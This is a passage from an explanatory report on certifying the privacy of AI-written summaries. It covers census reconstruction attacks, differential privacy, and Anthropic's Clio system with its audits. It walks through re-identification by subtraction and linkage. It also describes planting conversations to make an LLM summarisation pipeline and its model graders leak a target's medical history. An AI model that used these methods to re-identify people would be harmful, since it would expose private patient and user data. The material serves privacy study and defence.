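If a certificate reports a conformal set size, it should also give the attacker's first-guess success rate and an upper limit for it. With 47 correct guesses in 100 texts, the 95 percent upper limit is about 56 percent. A reader who sees that figure next to the median set size of 120 is much less likely to assume that a large set means the texts are protected.

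## Limiting what many outputs reveal together

A hospital can test every text its agent writes and still expose a patient, because someone may combine several texts about the same people. In an earlier example, the agent counted four Q fever patients, then three who were not veterinarians, and subtraction revealed one veterinarian. Subtraction can also reveal how long she stayed in hospital. If the average stay was six days for all four patients and three days for the other three, the stays total 24 and nine days, so the veterinarian stayed for 15 days.

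Refusing to answer questions about small groups doesn't stop several answers from together revealing one person's data. An agent that reports only on groups of 11 or more can still give the average stay for a ward's 40 patients, and then for the 39 who aren't veterinarians. Both answers satisfy the rule, but multiplying each average by its group size gives two totals, and the difference between them is the length of the one veterinarian's stay.

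### A census block solved by hand

A reconstruction attack works out individual records from published totals, and its simplest form is subtraction. For example, a census block, the smallest area for which the US Census Bureau publishes figures, might have seven residents. In this example, the statistical agency would withhold any figure based on only one or two people.

| Group | People | Median age | Mean age |
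|---|---|---|---|
| All residents | 7 | 30 | 38 |
| Female | 4 | 30 | 33.5 |
| Male | 3 | 30 | 44 |
| Black | 4 | 51 | 48.5 |
| White | 3 | 24 | 24 |
| Married adults | 4 | 51 | 54 |
| Black females | 3 | 36 | 36.7 |
| Black males, white males, white females | withheld | withheld | withheld |

On their own, the figures for males leave 30 possibilities. One male is 30 and the other two ages add up to 102, so they could be 1 and 101, 2 and 100, and so on up to 30 and 72. The other rows settle the matter:

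1. The four Black residents' ages add up to 194 and the three Black females' ages to 110, so the only Black male is 84.
2. The three males' ages add up to 132. One is 84 and the median is 30, so the third is 18.
3. The two younger males must be white. The three white residents' ages add up to 72, so the white female is 24.
4. The median age of the Black females is 36, so the other two ages add up to 74. For the median of all four Black residents to be 51, one of those two must be 66. The other is 8.

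An attacker now has the age, sex and race of all seven people, including the four in groups whose figures the agency withheld. Withholding more rows gives only limited protection. Without the row for Black females, two sets of residents fit the remaining figures. If the agency instead withholds the rows for females and males, eight sets fit, but the same four Black residents appear in all eight. Free software can solve the original block in about two seconds on a 2013 laptop.

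### The Census Bureau's attack on its own tables

Before publishing the 2010 census, the bureau swapped some households' data between areas. It then released more than 150 billion statistics in 180 sets of tables, most of them broken down by block. Because it assumed that totals were safer than individual records, it applied much stricter rules to files of records, releasing only a 10 percent sample and naming no area with fewer than 100,000 people.

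Abowd, Adams and colleagues tested that assumption for the bureau in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023). The figures below come from the study's 2025 version. The researchers used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to reconstruct each resident's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity.

Reconstructing the record of a block's only resident takes no mathematics. In one such block in Yankton, South Dakota, one table shows that the resident is white, another that he is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he isn't Hispanic. For larger blocks, the researchers turned every published count into an equation and had a program search for records that satisfied all the equations. Two of the tables gave the exact number of males and females in each of 38 age groups, so only race, ethnicity, and exact ages within the wider groups remained uncertain.

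The researchers then calculated how much any two solutions for the same block could differ. In 70 percent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one solution was possible. These blocks tend to be small, so they hold only about a third of the population. Nationwide, no alternative solution could differ in more than 20.1 percent of the records. An earlier run with 32 of the 34 tables had solved 65 percent of the blocks, so adding two tables about race exposed another 14 million people.

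Solving a block reproduces the bureau's file after swapping, so the solution can still be wrong about a real household. But swapping had changed little, since about 96 percent of the swapped records agreed with the originals.

In the last step, the researchers attached names to the reconstructed records by matching them on block, sex and age to lists of names. They counted a re-identification as confirmed if the reconstructed race and ethnicity agreed with the person's census answers.

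| Attacker's list of names | People matched | Confirmed | Share of matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial data from about 2010 | 166.1 million | 68.5 million | 41.2% |
| Accurate names, addresses, ages and sexes | 267.8 million | 208.5 million | 77.9% |

The accurate list came from the census itself. It represents what an attacker with good information about the targets might already have, such as an employer's staff records.

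### What the critics dispute

Confirmed re-identifications may reflect how similar a neighbourhood's residents are more than how well the attack works. *Demystifying the US Census Bureau's reconstruction attack* gives the example of a block with 100 residents, of whom 95 are white and evenly spread between the ages of 20 and 39. Someone who lists five white residents of each age in that range will get about 95 percent of the records right without learning anything about the other five people.

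The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, among others, argued that the bureau's attack did no better than this kind of guessing. They were right for the population as a whole. With the commercial list, an attacker who always guessed the most common race and ethnicity on the block would have been correct for 76.3 million people, compared with 68.5 million using the reconstruction.

The bureau's researchers reply that the comparison should be with what an attacker could infer if the person had never answered the census. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7 percent of residents are white, so anyone can guess that a particular resident is white. An attacker could make this guess even if the resident had never filled in the form, so it reveals nothing from the resident's own answers. The European draft guidelines use the same reasoning when they suggest producing a release with and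 without one person's record.

To separate the two kinds of inference, Abowd and colleagues looked at blocks with only one solution, and within those at people who were the only resident of their sex and age group and whose race or ethnicity differed from the block's most common one. These are the results with the accurate list of names:

| How the attacker fills in race and ethnicity | Correct for everyone matched | Correct for people unlike their neighbours |
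|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Most common answer on the block | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Random guess in proportion to the block's answers | 66.3% | 20.2% |

This convincingly answers the claim that the attack is only guesswork, but the study's abstract overstates the result by describing correct inferences for 3.4 million people "with 95% accuracy". The vulnerable group has 3.4 million members, but the attacker matched only 2.4 million of them, and the 95 percent accuracy applies only to those matches. The attack was right about 2.3 million people, or 68 percent of the group.

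Another objection is that an attacker can't tell right matches from wrong ones. With the commercial list, 59 percent of the matches were wrong. The bureau's researchers respond that anyone can check from public data whether a block has only one solution. That check shows what is in the swapped file, but not which households the bureau swapped or which entries in a list of names are out of date. To learn how often the matches are right, an outsider would need a sample of true answers, perhaps from a small survey. The bureau's published success rates provide part of this information.

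The researchers used race and ethnicity, which may seem like mild disclosures, as an illustration. They point out that other census tables could reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child, or more tenants than a lease allows. They didn't reconstruct households, so the study doesn't measure how well that would work. They also had a stake in the findings, since the lead author, John Abowd, had directed the bureau's move to the system the study defends.

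A hospital can use the dispute to check its own tests. If an agent guesses that a Q fever patient works with livestock, it may simply know how people catch Q fever. The hospital should compare how often the agent guesses correctly with and without the outputs that describe the patient, and look separately at the results for patients who are unlike the rest.

### Differential privacy and its budget

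The bureau's new system used differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any output. Let D and D′ be two versions of a data set that differ only in one person's record. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, and S any set of possible outputs. The procedure is differentially private with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for every such pair and every S,

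Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

D and D′ can be swapped, so the limit applies in both directions. If ε is 0, the person's record has no effect on the output, and since this holds for everyone, the output can't depend on the data. A larger ε allows more accurate outputs but weakens the protection.

| ε | Largest change in probability (e^ε) | Highest certainty for an attacker who starts at 50% |
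|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 times | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.995% |

The last column assumes an attacker who starts with even odds on, for example, whether the veterinarian was a patient. The limit holds whatever else the attacker knows and however good the attacker's software becomes, which no test with today's agents can guarantee. But differential privacy doesn't prevent conclusions about people in general. If a hospital publishes that livestock vets often catch Q fever, readers will suspect Q fever when their own vet falls ill, even if that vet was never a patient there.

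To protect a count, a program adds random noise that is usually about 1/ε in size. At an ε of 0.5, the agent's count of four Q fever patients would be off by two on average, and so would its count of the three who weren't veterinarians. That noise would hide the difference of one that exposed the veterinarian. A count of 4,000 patients would also be off by two on average, which hardly matters, so small groups lose the most accuracy.

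A user could ask for the same count 100 times and average the answers, and the average would usually round to the true number. This is why ε is treated as a budget. If each of two answers can change a probability by a factor of e^0.5, together they can change it by a factor of e^0.5 × e^0.5 = e^1, so their ε values add. Under this rule, called basic composition, ten releases at ε = 0.5 have a total ε of 5, and the largest change in probability rises from a factor of 1.65 to a factor of 148.

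More precise accounting methods can give a smaller total, sometimes by allowing a tiny probability, called δ (delta), that the limit fails. The basic rule holds even when each question depends on the previous answers, as in a conversation with an agent.

### The 2020 census and the plans for 2030

For the 2020 census, the bureau published exact state populations, which determine each state's seats in Congress, and added noise to the detailed figures that states use to draw voting districts. Abowd and colleagues tested the system by running it on the 2010 data and repeating their attack. They compared it with swapping 5 percent or 50 percent of households. The results again concern the 3.4 million people unlike their neighbours and an attacker with an accurate list:

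| Protection | People matched | Share of matches correct |
|---|---|---|
| As published in 2010 | 2.4 million | 95.2% |
| 5% of households swapped | 3.2 million | 97.4% |
| 50% of households swapped | 2.0 million | 77.9% |
| The 2020 system | 0.7 million | 21.8% |

Random guesses in proportion to the block's answers were right 20.2 percent of the time, so against the 2020 system this attack did little better than guessing. The 2010 method gave more protection than the 5 percent experiment mainly because the bureau had concentrated its swaps on the households most at risk.

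Many users of the data thought the loss of accuracy was too great. Early tests raised fears that noise would make the figures unusable for redistricting, and Republican officials in Alabama sued to block the system. The suit failed, and mapmakers across the country used the noisy figures, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). When the Commerce Department banned noise in June 2026, a spokesperson said its "indiscriminate use" had undermined confidence in the statistics, but did not answer a request for examples.

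The ban goes beyond differential privacy. The Census Bureau also counts synthetic data and record swapping, the main protection of the 2010 census, as noise, so the order rules them out too. That leaves coarsening and suppression, which Johnson and Bowen compare to the standards of the 1980 census in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*.

By late 2026, the Census Bureau had decided which methods it would not use in 2030, but not how much detail it would remove instead. Its *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* now carries a notice that the plans it describes are out of date. The bureau intends to release a demonstration product for public comment in mid-2027. A new administration could revoke the order before the 2030 count.

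Coarsening can stop a reconstruction attack if it removes enough detail. The 2010 block tables already grouped most adult ages into ranges, and the attack worked within those ranges. Abowd told NPR, in a report republished by Michigan Public, that coarsening alone would "drastically" reduce the detail of redistricting data and that most mapmakers would probably find the result unusable. At a conference in August 2026, bureau officials conceded that they could no longer publish some data they had released in the past, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. Quinterno (2026) reports in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* that the bureau has also indefinitely delayed the 2025 one-year results of its American Community Survey.

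### Why an agent's answers are harder to protect

The Census Bureau can list every table before it publishes any of them, work out what they reveal together and divide a privacy budget among them. The hospital can't list its agent's answers in advance, because users make up their questions as they go. It could check each new answer against everything the agent has already said, but the work grows so quickly with the number of answers that computer scientists came to prefer adding noise. The hospital would also have to turn each answer into an equation, which is easy for "four patients" but not for "she was anxious to get home before lambing finished".

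Outputs that each pass separately can still identify someone when combined. For example, an agent might give three answers that clearly concern the same patient in a hospital with 400 patients. The first answer fits 40 patients, the second 30 and the third 20, so each has a k well above 11. If the three details are unrelated, the expected number of patients who fit all three by chance is only 400 × 0.1 × 0.075 × 0.05 = 0.15, so the patient herself is probably the only match.

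The risks also accumulate when a reader can't link the outputs to each other. If a patient appears in ten summaries and each carries an independent 9 percent risk of identification, the chance that at least one identifies her is 61 percent.

Refusals can also reveal information. Suppose an agent reports counts of zero but refuses to report counts from one to ten. A user who asks how many veterinarians had Q fever and gets a refusal learns that at least one did. The agent should decide whether to refuse from the question alone, so that it refuses in the same way whether the answer is zero or one.

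A hospital can avoid much of this by offering a fixed menu of questions and certifying all the answers together, as a statistical office does with its tables. If users need to ask their own questions, a separate program can add noise to each count and stop answering when the privacy budget runs out. With a total ε of 5 and 0.5 per answer, it stops after ten answers. The budget has to cover everyone who might share what they learn, because two colleagues with a budget of 5 each can pool their answers and reach a total ε of 10. Last month's answers about the same patients also still count, even if the hospital sets a new budget every month.

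Where neither option is practical, the hospital can log everything the agent tells each user and have an attacking agent try to identify patients from the whole log. This tests only past conversations, so the answer to a user's next question could still add enough information to identify a patient.

### Where noise can enter a text

In the simplest arrangement, a program calculates statistics and adds noise to them, and a language model that never sees the patients' records writes a paragraph about the noisy statistics. Processing a differentially private result without going back to the data leaves the privacy guarantee intact, so the model can phrase the paragraph in any way. The guarantee covers the paragraph only if every fact in it about the patients comes from the noisy statistics. Google's private system for drawing insights from chatbot conversations, described in the next section,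 follows a similar principle.

Noise can also be added during training. The training program limits how much each example can change the model, then adds noise to each change. The resulting privacy guarantee covers only the *training examples*. It doesn't cover the veterinarian's chart if an agent opens it while answering a question, because the chart is then part of the agent's input, not its training data. A hospital that buys a "differentially private model" could easily overlook this.

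A third place to add randomness is the choice of words. A model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, and a program can combine its predictions from many patients' records and randomise the choice so that no single record has much influence. Each word uses some of the privacy budget. The method suits descriptions of groups because it is designed to leave out details found in only one record.

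Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, measured what noise in training does to the prose. They trained five open models on three collections of text at an ε of 1, 5 and 10, and once without privacy. The collections were interviews with people who had known someone who died, summaries of books, and Reddit posts about mental health. The models then wrote new texts in the same style. Average lengths for three of the models, in tokens (words or pieces of words), were:

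| Collection | Original texts | Model trained without privacy | Model trained at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews about deaths | 180 | 184–203 | 31–105 |
| Book summaries | 495 | 410–516 | 164–196 |
| Reddit posts | 142 | 144–153 | 62–84 |

The private texts got longer as the privacy limit, ε, loosened from 1 to 5 and then 10. At an ε of 1, they were about 43 percent shorter than texts written without privacy in the best case and 83 percent shorter in the worst. The abstract gives the smallest loss as 77 percent, which is a misreading of the best-case ratio, where the texts without privacy were 1.77 times as long. The private texts also had more grammatical errors and repeated phrases more often.

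The artificial texts were less useful for tasks that required more detail. A program trained on the artificial interviews to recognise causes of death was 84 to 87 percent accurate at an ε of 1, and 87 to 88 percent accurate without privacy protection. For sorting books into 227 genres, accuracy fell from between 31 and 40 percent to about 10 percent. A hospital might use private artificial notes to train software that sorts patients into broad categories, but it couldn't use them to tell a doctor about the veterinarian, because no artificial note is about her.

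### Rewriting one document

To protect a particular text, a program can add noise to the text itself. This usually relies on *local* differential privacy, which compares any two possible texts x and x′ instead of two data sets. For every possible output z,

Pr[M(x) = z] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = z]

A small ε would require the rewritten summary of the veterinarian's case to be almost as likely to appear if the original had described somebody's hip fracture. That protects her, but a doctor who reads the summary learns nothing reliable about Q fever. No technique can avoid this, because an accurate account of one patient has to depend on that patient's record. For summaries about one person, a certifier will normally have to rely on k and on attacks.

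Researchers often use a looser definition that scales ε by how far apart two texts are. Words with similar uses, such as "veterinarian" and "farmer", become hard to tell apart, while "veterinarian" and "violinist" may remain easy to tell apart. The program turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects how people use it, adds noise to them, and replaces the word with the one whose numbers are nearest to the result.

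In *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution*, Meisenbacher, Kleinert and Matthes (2026) studied how to divide a document's privacy budget among its words. An even split adds the same noise to "veterinarian" and "treated", but a better split might add more to "veterinarian", which is more revealing, and less to "treated". They compared five ways of dividing a text into phrases and six ways of splitting the budget, on two sets of online reviews at three privacy levels, for 180 combinations in all.

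No combination was best for both privacy and usefulness, and Xin and colleagues found the same trade-off in private rewriting. Combinations with the same total budget gave significantly different results, so a certifier who knows only the ε of a rewritten text can't tell how well the rewriting protects anyone in practice. The method also skips common words such as "she" unless they fall inside a longer phrase, which could leave a patient's sex in the text.

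The budgets were large. The strictest level allowed 0.1 per word, or 5.2 for an average review in one set and 18.7 in the other. At the loosest level, the totals were 260 and 935. Under the looser definition, these numbers don't convert directly into the probabilities in the earlier table, because the limit also depends on the distance between texts. A certificate that gives an ε for rewritten text therefore has to state the definition and how the program measures distance.

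### A document is not a person

Meisenbacher and colleagues' guarantee applies to each document separately. One of their two review datasets contains 10,000 reviews by ten people, an average of 1,000 each. Even at the strictest level, an ε of 18.7 per review, basic composition gives the average author a total ε of 18,700. An ε that high offers the author no meaningful protection, even though each review meets its own limit.

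The same thing can happen with a model trained on hospital notes. If the training program guarantees an ε of 1 for each note and the veterinarian has eight notes, her ε is 8, so including her notes could change the probability of an output by a factor of up to nearly 3,000. The hospital can avoid this by having the training program treat all of a patient's notes as a single example. The program then has to add more noise for the same ε or use fewer notes from each patient.

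Grouping by patient still leaves out other patients' notes that mention her. Her husband's chart may say that his wife was in hospital with Q fever, and a farmer's chart may say that he caught it "from the same ewes as the vet". To give her the full guarantee, the hospital would have to find every such note and count it as hers, but a search for her name would miss both of these.

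## A case: AI-written summaries of Claude conversations

Anthropic's system for describing how people use its model Claude relies on several imperfect safeguards in sequence, without a formal guarantee like differential privacy. In August 2026 Anthropic published some of the resulting text, an account of the attackers it had considered, and the outcome of an outside attempt to identify users. Anthropic doesn't call these documents a certificate, but they contain much of the information a certificate would.

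### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues introduced the system in *Clio* (2024), and Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. A program groups conversations that have similar answers.
3. The program drops any group with too few accounts or too few conversations.
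4. A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again leaving out private details.
5. Another model grades each description for privacy, and the system removes those that fail.

An analyst sees only the descriptions and some counts. One group in the 2024 paper had the title "Roleplay as Dungeon Master for tabletop RPG adventures". Each step has a rough counterpart in statistical disclosure control:

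| Step in Clio | Counterpart in tables | Difference in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising without private details | Removing direct identifiers and coarsening the rest | No fixed list defines what is private |
| Grouping | Publishing totals instead of records | Members share a topic but not identical values |
| Dropping small groups | Suppressing small cells | The minimum counts members, not people who fit the description |
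| Describing each group | Labelling a category | The wording can include a detail from one member |
| Grading | A final check before release | The grader estimates k without counting anyone |

A minimum group size protects people less in a written summary than in a table. Suppose 50 people, including the veterinarian, ask Claude about illnesses they caught from animals. In a table, the label "illness caught from an animal" would be true of all 50. A written summary might add "including an infection during lambing", which could come from her conversation alone, so k for that phrase may be 1.

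Tamkin and colleagues thought formal guarantees were difficult to apply to such rich descriptions, and relied on each layer to catch details that the others missed. If four safeguards each missed a tenth of the private details independently, only one detail in 10,000 would get past all four. But they acknowledge that failures may be correlated. Clio ran on Claude models, so a phrase that one model failed to recognise as identifying could easily get past the next.

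### The 2024 test

The grader scores text from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the text could single out an individual or a small group, and a score of 3 means it narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people. Tamkin and colleagues counted 3 and above as acceptable. This threshold corresponds to a k in the thousands, far above the usual 11, but Zheng and colleagues found that language models often overestimate k.

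In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10 percent of the originals scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5 percent of the summaries after the first step. Nearly all the final descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

These results depend on the grader, so the researchers tested it on 1,237 descriptions, after adding fictional private details such as names and addresses to about half of them. The grader classified 98 percent correctly. An added name is probably easier to notice than a phrase like "lambing calls", so the grader's accuracy on indirect clues could be much lower.

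The test also covered far fewer descriptions than its 5,000 conversations might suggest. With 100 conversations per group, the size Tamkin and colleagues assume when estimating costs, there would be about 50 descriptions. Even with a perfect grader, finding no private information in 50 descriptions would only support an upper limit of 5.8 percent on the share that contain it.

### Three outside studies

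In 2026 Anthropic let three research groups use the system to study their own questions: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains the procedure. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final questions, and Anthropic ran the system itself. The researchers received descriptions and counts but never saw a conversation. The studies excluded business customers' conversations, which might have revealed company secrets.

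Anthropic's staff read every description before sharing it, and altered or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of the descriptions in each study. The redactions that Anthropic explains were made to hide how users had evaded its safeguards, so these figures don't show how often private information got through the automatic steps. A certificate would need a separate count of the changes that reviewers made for privacy.

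The reviewers also could not easily check whether a description was accurate, since nobody reads the underlying conversations. Anthropic warns that the system tends to describe conversations uncharitably, for example by calling legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". A reader who linked someone to a group with such a label could believe something private and unfair about that person.

Anthropic then published the descriptions from all three studies, so the recipients now include anyone with an internet connection.

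### The threat model

A threat model lists the attacks a system has to withstand. Anthropic's threat model adopts the EDPB's three draft criteria and the UK's motivated intruder. It assumes the intruder has the most capable AI models available and knows how the system works, which questions the researchers asked and how many conversations they sampled. Anthropic doesn't treat any of this as secret, so it avoids the mistake Australia's health department made.

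The threat model covers four kinds of harm. An attacker might link a named person to their use of Claude, learn a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, learn something about a small group such as a local congregation, or connect an organisation to a confidential activity. The threat model is broader than HIPAA's test, which concerns only identification.

An attack can succeed without reducing the candidates to one person. Anthropic sets no fixed minimum for the number of candidates, because the acceptable number depends on how sensitive the finding is. It is less worried about an attack that leaves 20 real people who might like swimming than about one that leaves 20 who might want advice on ending a relationship. This is more sensible than applying a k of 11 to every topic. But unless someone sets a minimum for each level of sensitivity before the test, the data holder can see that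 an attack left 20 candidates and then decide that the topic wasn't very sensitive.

Anthropic also acknowledges that readers can sometimes recover a count it has suppressed. If a group of 100 conversations has 70 percent with low frustration and 29 percent with medium frustration, the one remaining conversation must have had high frustration. Statistical offices often suppress a second cell to prevent this subtraction. Anthropic counts the recovery of a suppressed count as a harm only if it leads to one of the four disclosures above. That is reasonable for one anonymous user's frustration, but a hospital couldn't apply the same rule to a diagnosis, because its readers may know who the patients are.

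Anthropic is not very worried that combining its studies could identify people, because each study uses a different random sample. It says it would reconsider if it ran several studies on the same sample or followed users over time.

The threat model limits the attacker's outside information to what a member of the public could reasonably obtain. This excludes the neighbour, who has been the hardest attacker to protect against throughout the veterinarian's case. It also excludes a husband who knows roughly what his wife asked Claude and when. Random sampling gives her some protection, because he can't be sure that her conversation was in the study.

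### The audit at Imperial College London

Anthropic gave the threat model and the descriptions to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which specialises in attacking systems to find their weaknesses. The auditors had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more if they needed it. They didn't identify any user or find any violation of the threat model.

This is encouraging, especially since AI agents had traced some of the individual interviews that Anthropic published in 2025. But it is hard to derive a limit on the risk from it, because Anthropic doesn't report how many descriptions the auditors attacked. At the $1 to $4 per profile that Lermen and colleagues paid, $1,000 would cover 250 to 1,000 attempts. If the auditors had made 250 independent attempts on randomly chosen descriptions and all had failed, the upper limit on the risk would be 1.2 percent.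 They may well have concentrated on the most promising descriptions, which is a better way to find a leak but doesn't measure the average risk.

Anthropic also doesn't report whether the auditors first tested their methods on descriptions known to identify someone, the kind of check that Brännvall and colleagues recommend.

The auditors did link one description to a popular open-source project with high confidence, because the description repeated wording peculiar to that software. Anthropic doesn't consider this a violation, since many unrelated people use the project and the link didn't identify any of them. Anthropic also thinks a private tool is very unlikely to be identified this way, because many unrelated people would have to be using it.

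That argument is sound if a description includes only wording that many members of the group share. The minimum group size doesn't ensure this, as the lambing example showed. The auditors' finding is direct evidence that distinctive wording can survive all five steps and a human review, although the wording was harmless in this case.

Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group, change how the system writes descriptions so that they repeat distinctive wording less often, and use the auditors' linking method on future releases before publishing them.

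### The dispute over planted conversations

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that an attacker who planted conversations could expose a target's medical history in up to 65 percent of simulated cases. The researchers tested the attack on a local copy of Clio, using invented patients, and fewer patients were vulnerable in larger collections. Kairouz works at Google and helped develop a rival system, described below.

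Anthropic considers such planting possible but far too difficult for what an attacker would gain. It publishes a study's sampling window only after the study, so an outsider wouldn't know when to act or what the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in a random sample from a very large volume of traffic and get past automated and human review.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that the pilot weakens this argument. Outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and publishing the descriptions gives them a reason to attempt an attack. The protection then depends mainly on how hard it is to insert enough conversations, possibly millions. Annamalai and colleagues say malicious actors reportedly do this routinely. They also argue that an audit is most informative when it assumes a stronger attacker than the one who seems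 most practical today.

Anthropic considered a malicious researcher only as someone who might misuse the design of a study, and separately considered planting as something an outsider might try. The objection concerns one person who can do both, and neither of Anthropic's answers fully covers that. Random sampling and human review would still hinder such a person, so the 65 percent is a poor estimate of the risk to real users. But it is good evidence that the layers can all fail together, which the 2024 test was not designed to detect. The AI graders in these experiments missed major leaks, despite the 98 percent accuracy on added names and addresses.

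*Research highlight*, by the privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines (writing as Ted), compares the case to cryptography, where nobody takes a new method seriously until its designers have stated their assumptions about attackers and analysed its security. Anthropic's 2026 threat model meets the first requirement. Desfontaines wrote in March that Clio might not need differential privacy in practice, partly because he understood that Anthropic wasn't sharing the data publicly. The pilot's descriptions are now public, so that reason no longer applies to them.

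### Checking with known secrets

One way to test whether a system leaks is to plant known secrets in its input and look for them in its output. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and unusual phrases in many of them. A program then grouped the conversations and described each group by quoting examples from it.

Of the 52 groups that contained a planted secret, 50 (96.2 percent) leaked at least one. Only 2.8 percent of the secrets leaked, because each description quoted just a few conversations. A data holder that reported only the 2.8 percent would hide that almost every published description contained a leak.

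Mehta then dropped groups with fewer than 25 conversations and removed anything that looked like an email address, a phone number or a ZIP code. The test found no leaked secrets, but the number of published groups fell by 41 percent, from 54 to 32. The redaction program also had patterns for the planted secrets, which makes the result less impressive. The test detected only exact copies, so a paraphrase such as "the vet who fell ill at lambing" would have gone undetected. The minimum of 25 applied to conversations rather than users, so all the conversations in a group could have come from one user.

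*CanaryBench* didn't test Clio, whose models are instructed to summarise and leave out private details. But the same approach could supply what the Imperial audit lacked. Anthropic could add conversations about invented people to a private copy of a study, including some with indirect clues, and count how many the auditors found.

### Urania and the cost of a guarantee

Google's *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) follows a similar sequence to Clio but adds noise. A differentially private program finds the centres of the groups, and another adds noise to the size of each group before dropping the small ones. A model then picks up to five keywords from a prepared list for each sampled conversation. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes each group's description from the most common keywords without seeing any conversation.

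The model that writes the description therefore receives no private details that it could reveal. Clio requires each group to have a minimum number of members, but a phrase in the group's description may come from only one of them. Urania selects keywords by their noisy counts, so one conversation has only a limited effect on which keywords the model receives.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on public chatbot conversations and measured how many of the topics in an ordinary system's descriptions also appeared in Urania's. The totals below add up the ε values of the four steps that used private data:

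| Total ε | Largest change in probability | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 24 million times | 72% |
| 14 | 1.2 million times | 46% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 27% |
| 5 | 148 times | 8% |

As ε fell from 17 to 5, the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even an ε of 5 is a weak privacy guarantee, and the settings that kept most of the topics provided very little protection.

AI judges still preferred Urania's descriptions to the ordinary ones 62 to 70 percent of the time. This preference probably reflects the judges more than the quality of the descriptions. For example, when a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the ordinary system filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". When a model scored each kind of description separately, both averaged below 1.4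 out of 5.

*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) also cites an experiment in which an attacker tried to tell whether a sensitive conversation was in the data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attacker scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the ordinary system. Knop and Liu call Urania's protection significantly stronger, but with only 200 runs, half of which included the conversation, a gap that small could easily be chance. The better argument for Urania is its proof, which doesn't depend on this attacker.

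Urania's design may also protect people in ways that ε doesn't measure. Desfontaines reports that Urania resisted the planted-conversation attack much better than Clio did, even at an ε of 25, which provides almost no formal guarantee. The restriction to keywords probably accounts for much of this resistance.

With enough data, the formal guarantee can be strong. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) uses Urania on a random sample of 2.1 million conversations with Google's Gemini and reports a total ε of at most 0.04. At that level, an attacker who starts at even odds can become at most 51 percent confident. The study describes broad activities, such as turning photos into oil paintings, but noise made it impossible to compare users' wording precisely.

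The guarantee covers one conversation at a time. By basic composition, a user with 100 conversations in the data could have a total ε of 4, enough to raise an attacker's confidence in a guess about that user from 50 to 98 percent. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) proposes a method that protects all of a user's records together by capping how much each user can contribute. The analyst has to choose the topics in advance, so the method can't find unexpected ones. It also includes a program that checks the model's description against the noisy figures, because a description can be private and still misstate them.

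For detailed questions, a private table may be more useful than private prose. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) used noisy statistics to generate an artificial table of conversations and had a model answer questions from it. The model answered 53 to 72 percent correctly, compared with 3 to 23 percent when it worked from Urania's descriptions. Urania is meant for exploration rather than specific questions, and Chen and colleagues note that their reference answers may have favoured their own system. The result still suggests that a data holder who needs particular facts should release a noisy table and have a model write about it.

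### What a certificate would still need

The audit supports the claim that a skilled team with two weeks, public information and $1,000 in AI credits didn't identify anyone from these three sets of descriptions. That result is worth stating in a certificate, but it doesn't support a numerical limit on the risk, or any claim about attackers who know a user personally or can plant conversations.

To support a numerical limit, Anthropic would have to report how many descriptions the auditors attacked, how they chose them, and how often the same methods succeeded on planted cases. It should also publish the minimum group sizes for each study, which the appendix leaves out, and decide in advance how many candidates it requires for sensitive topics such as health. The auditors could attack the most unusual descriptions separately. Someone could test planting on a private copy, with an attacker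 who knows the study's design.

A hospital can more safely reuse the procedure than rely on the result. Claude has a vast number of users, and a reader can't tell whose conversations were in a random sample, whereas a hospital has far fewer patients, and readers often know who some of them are. A system like Clio would drop a group of only four Q fever patients and publish nothing about the disease. To tell a doctor about the veterinarian's case, the hospital has to release a summary about one person. Clio is designed never to publish such a summary, and the Imperial auditors never tested one.

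## Signing, dating and withdrawing the certificate

The veterinarian's summary can't leave the hospital as de-identified text until somebody takes responsibility for it. HIPAA requires "a person" to make the expert determination, so an agent's assurance that its text is anonymous doesn't count.

### Who may sign and what goes in the file

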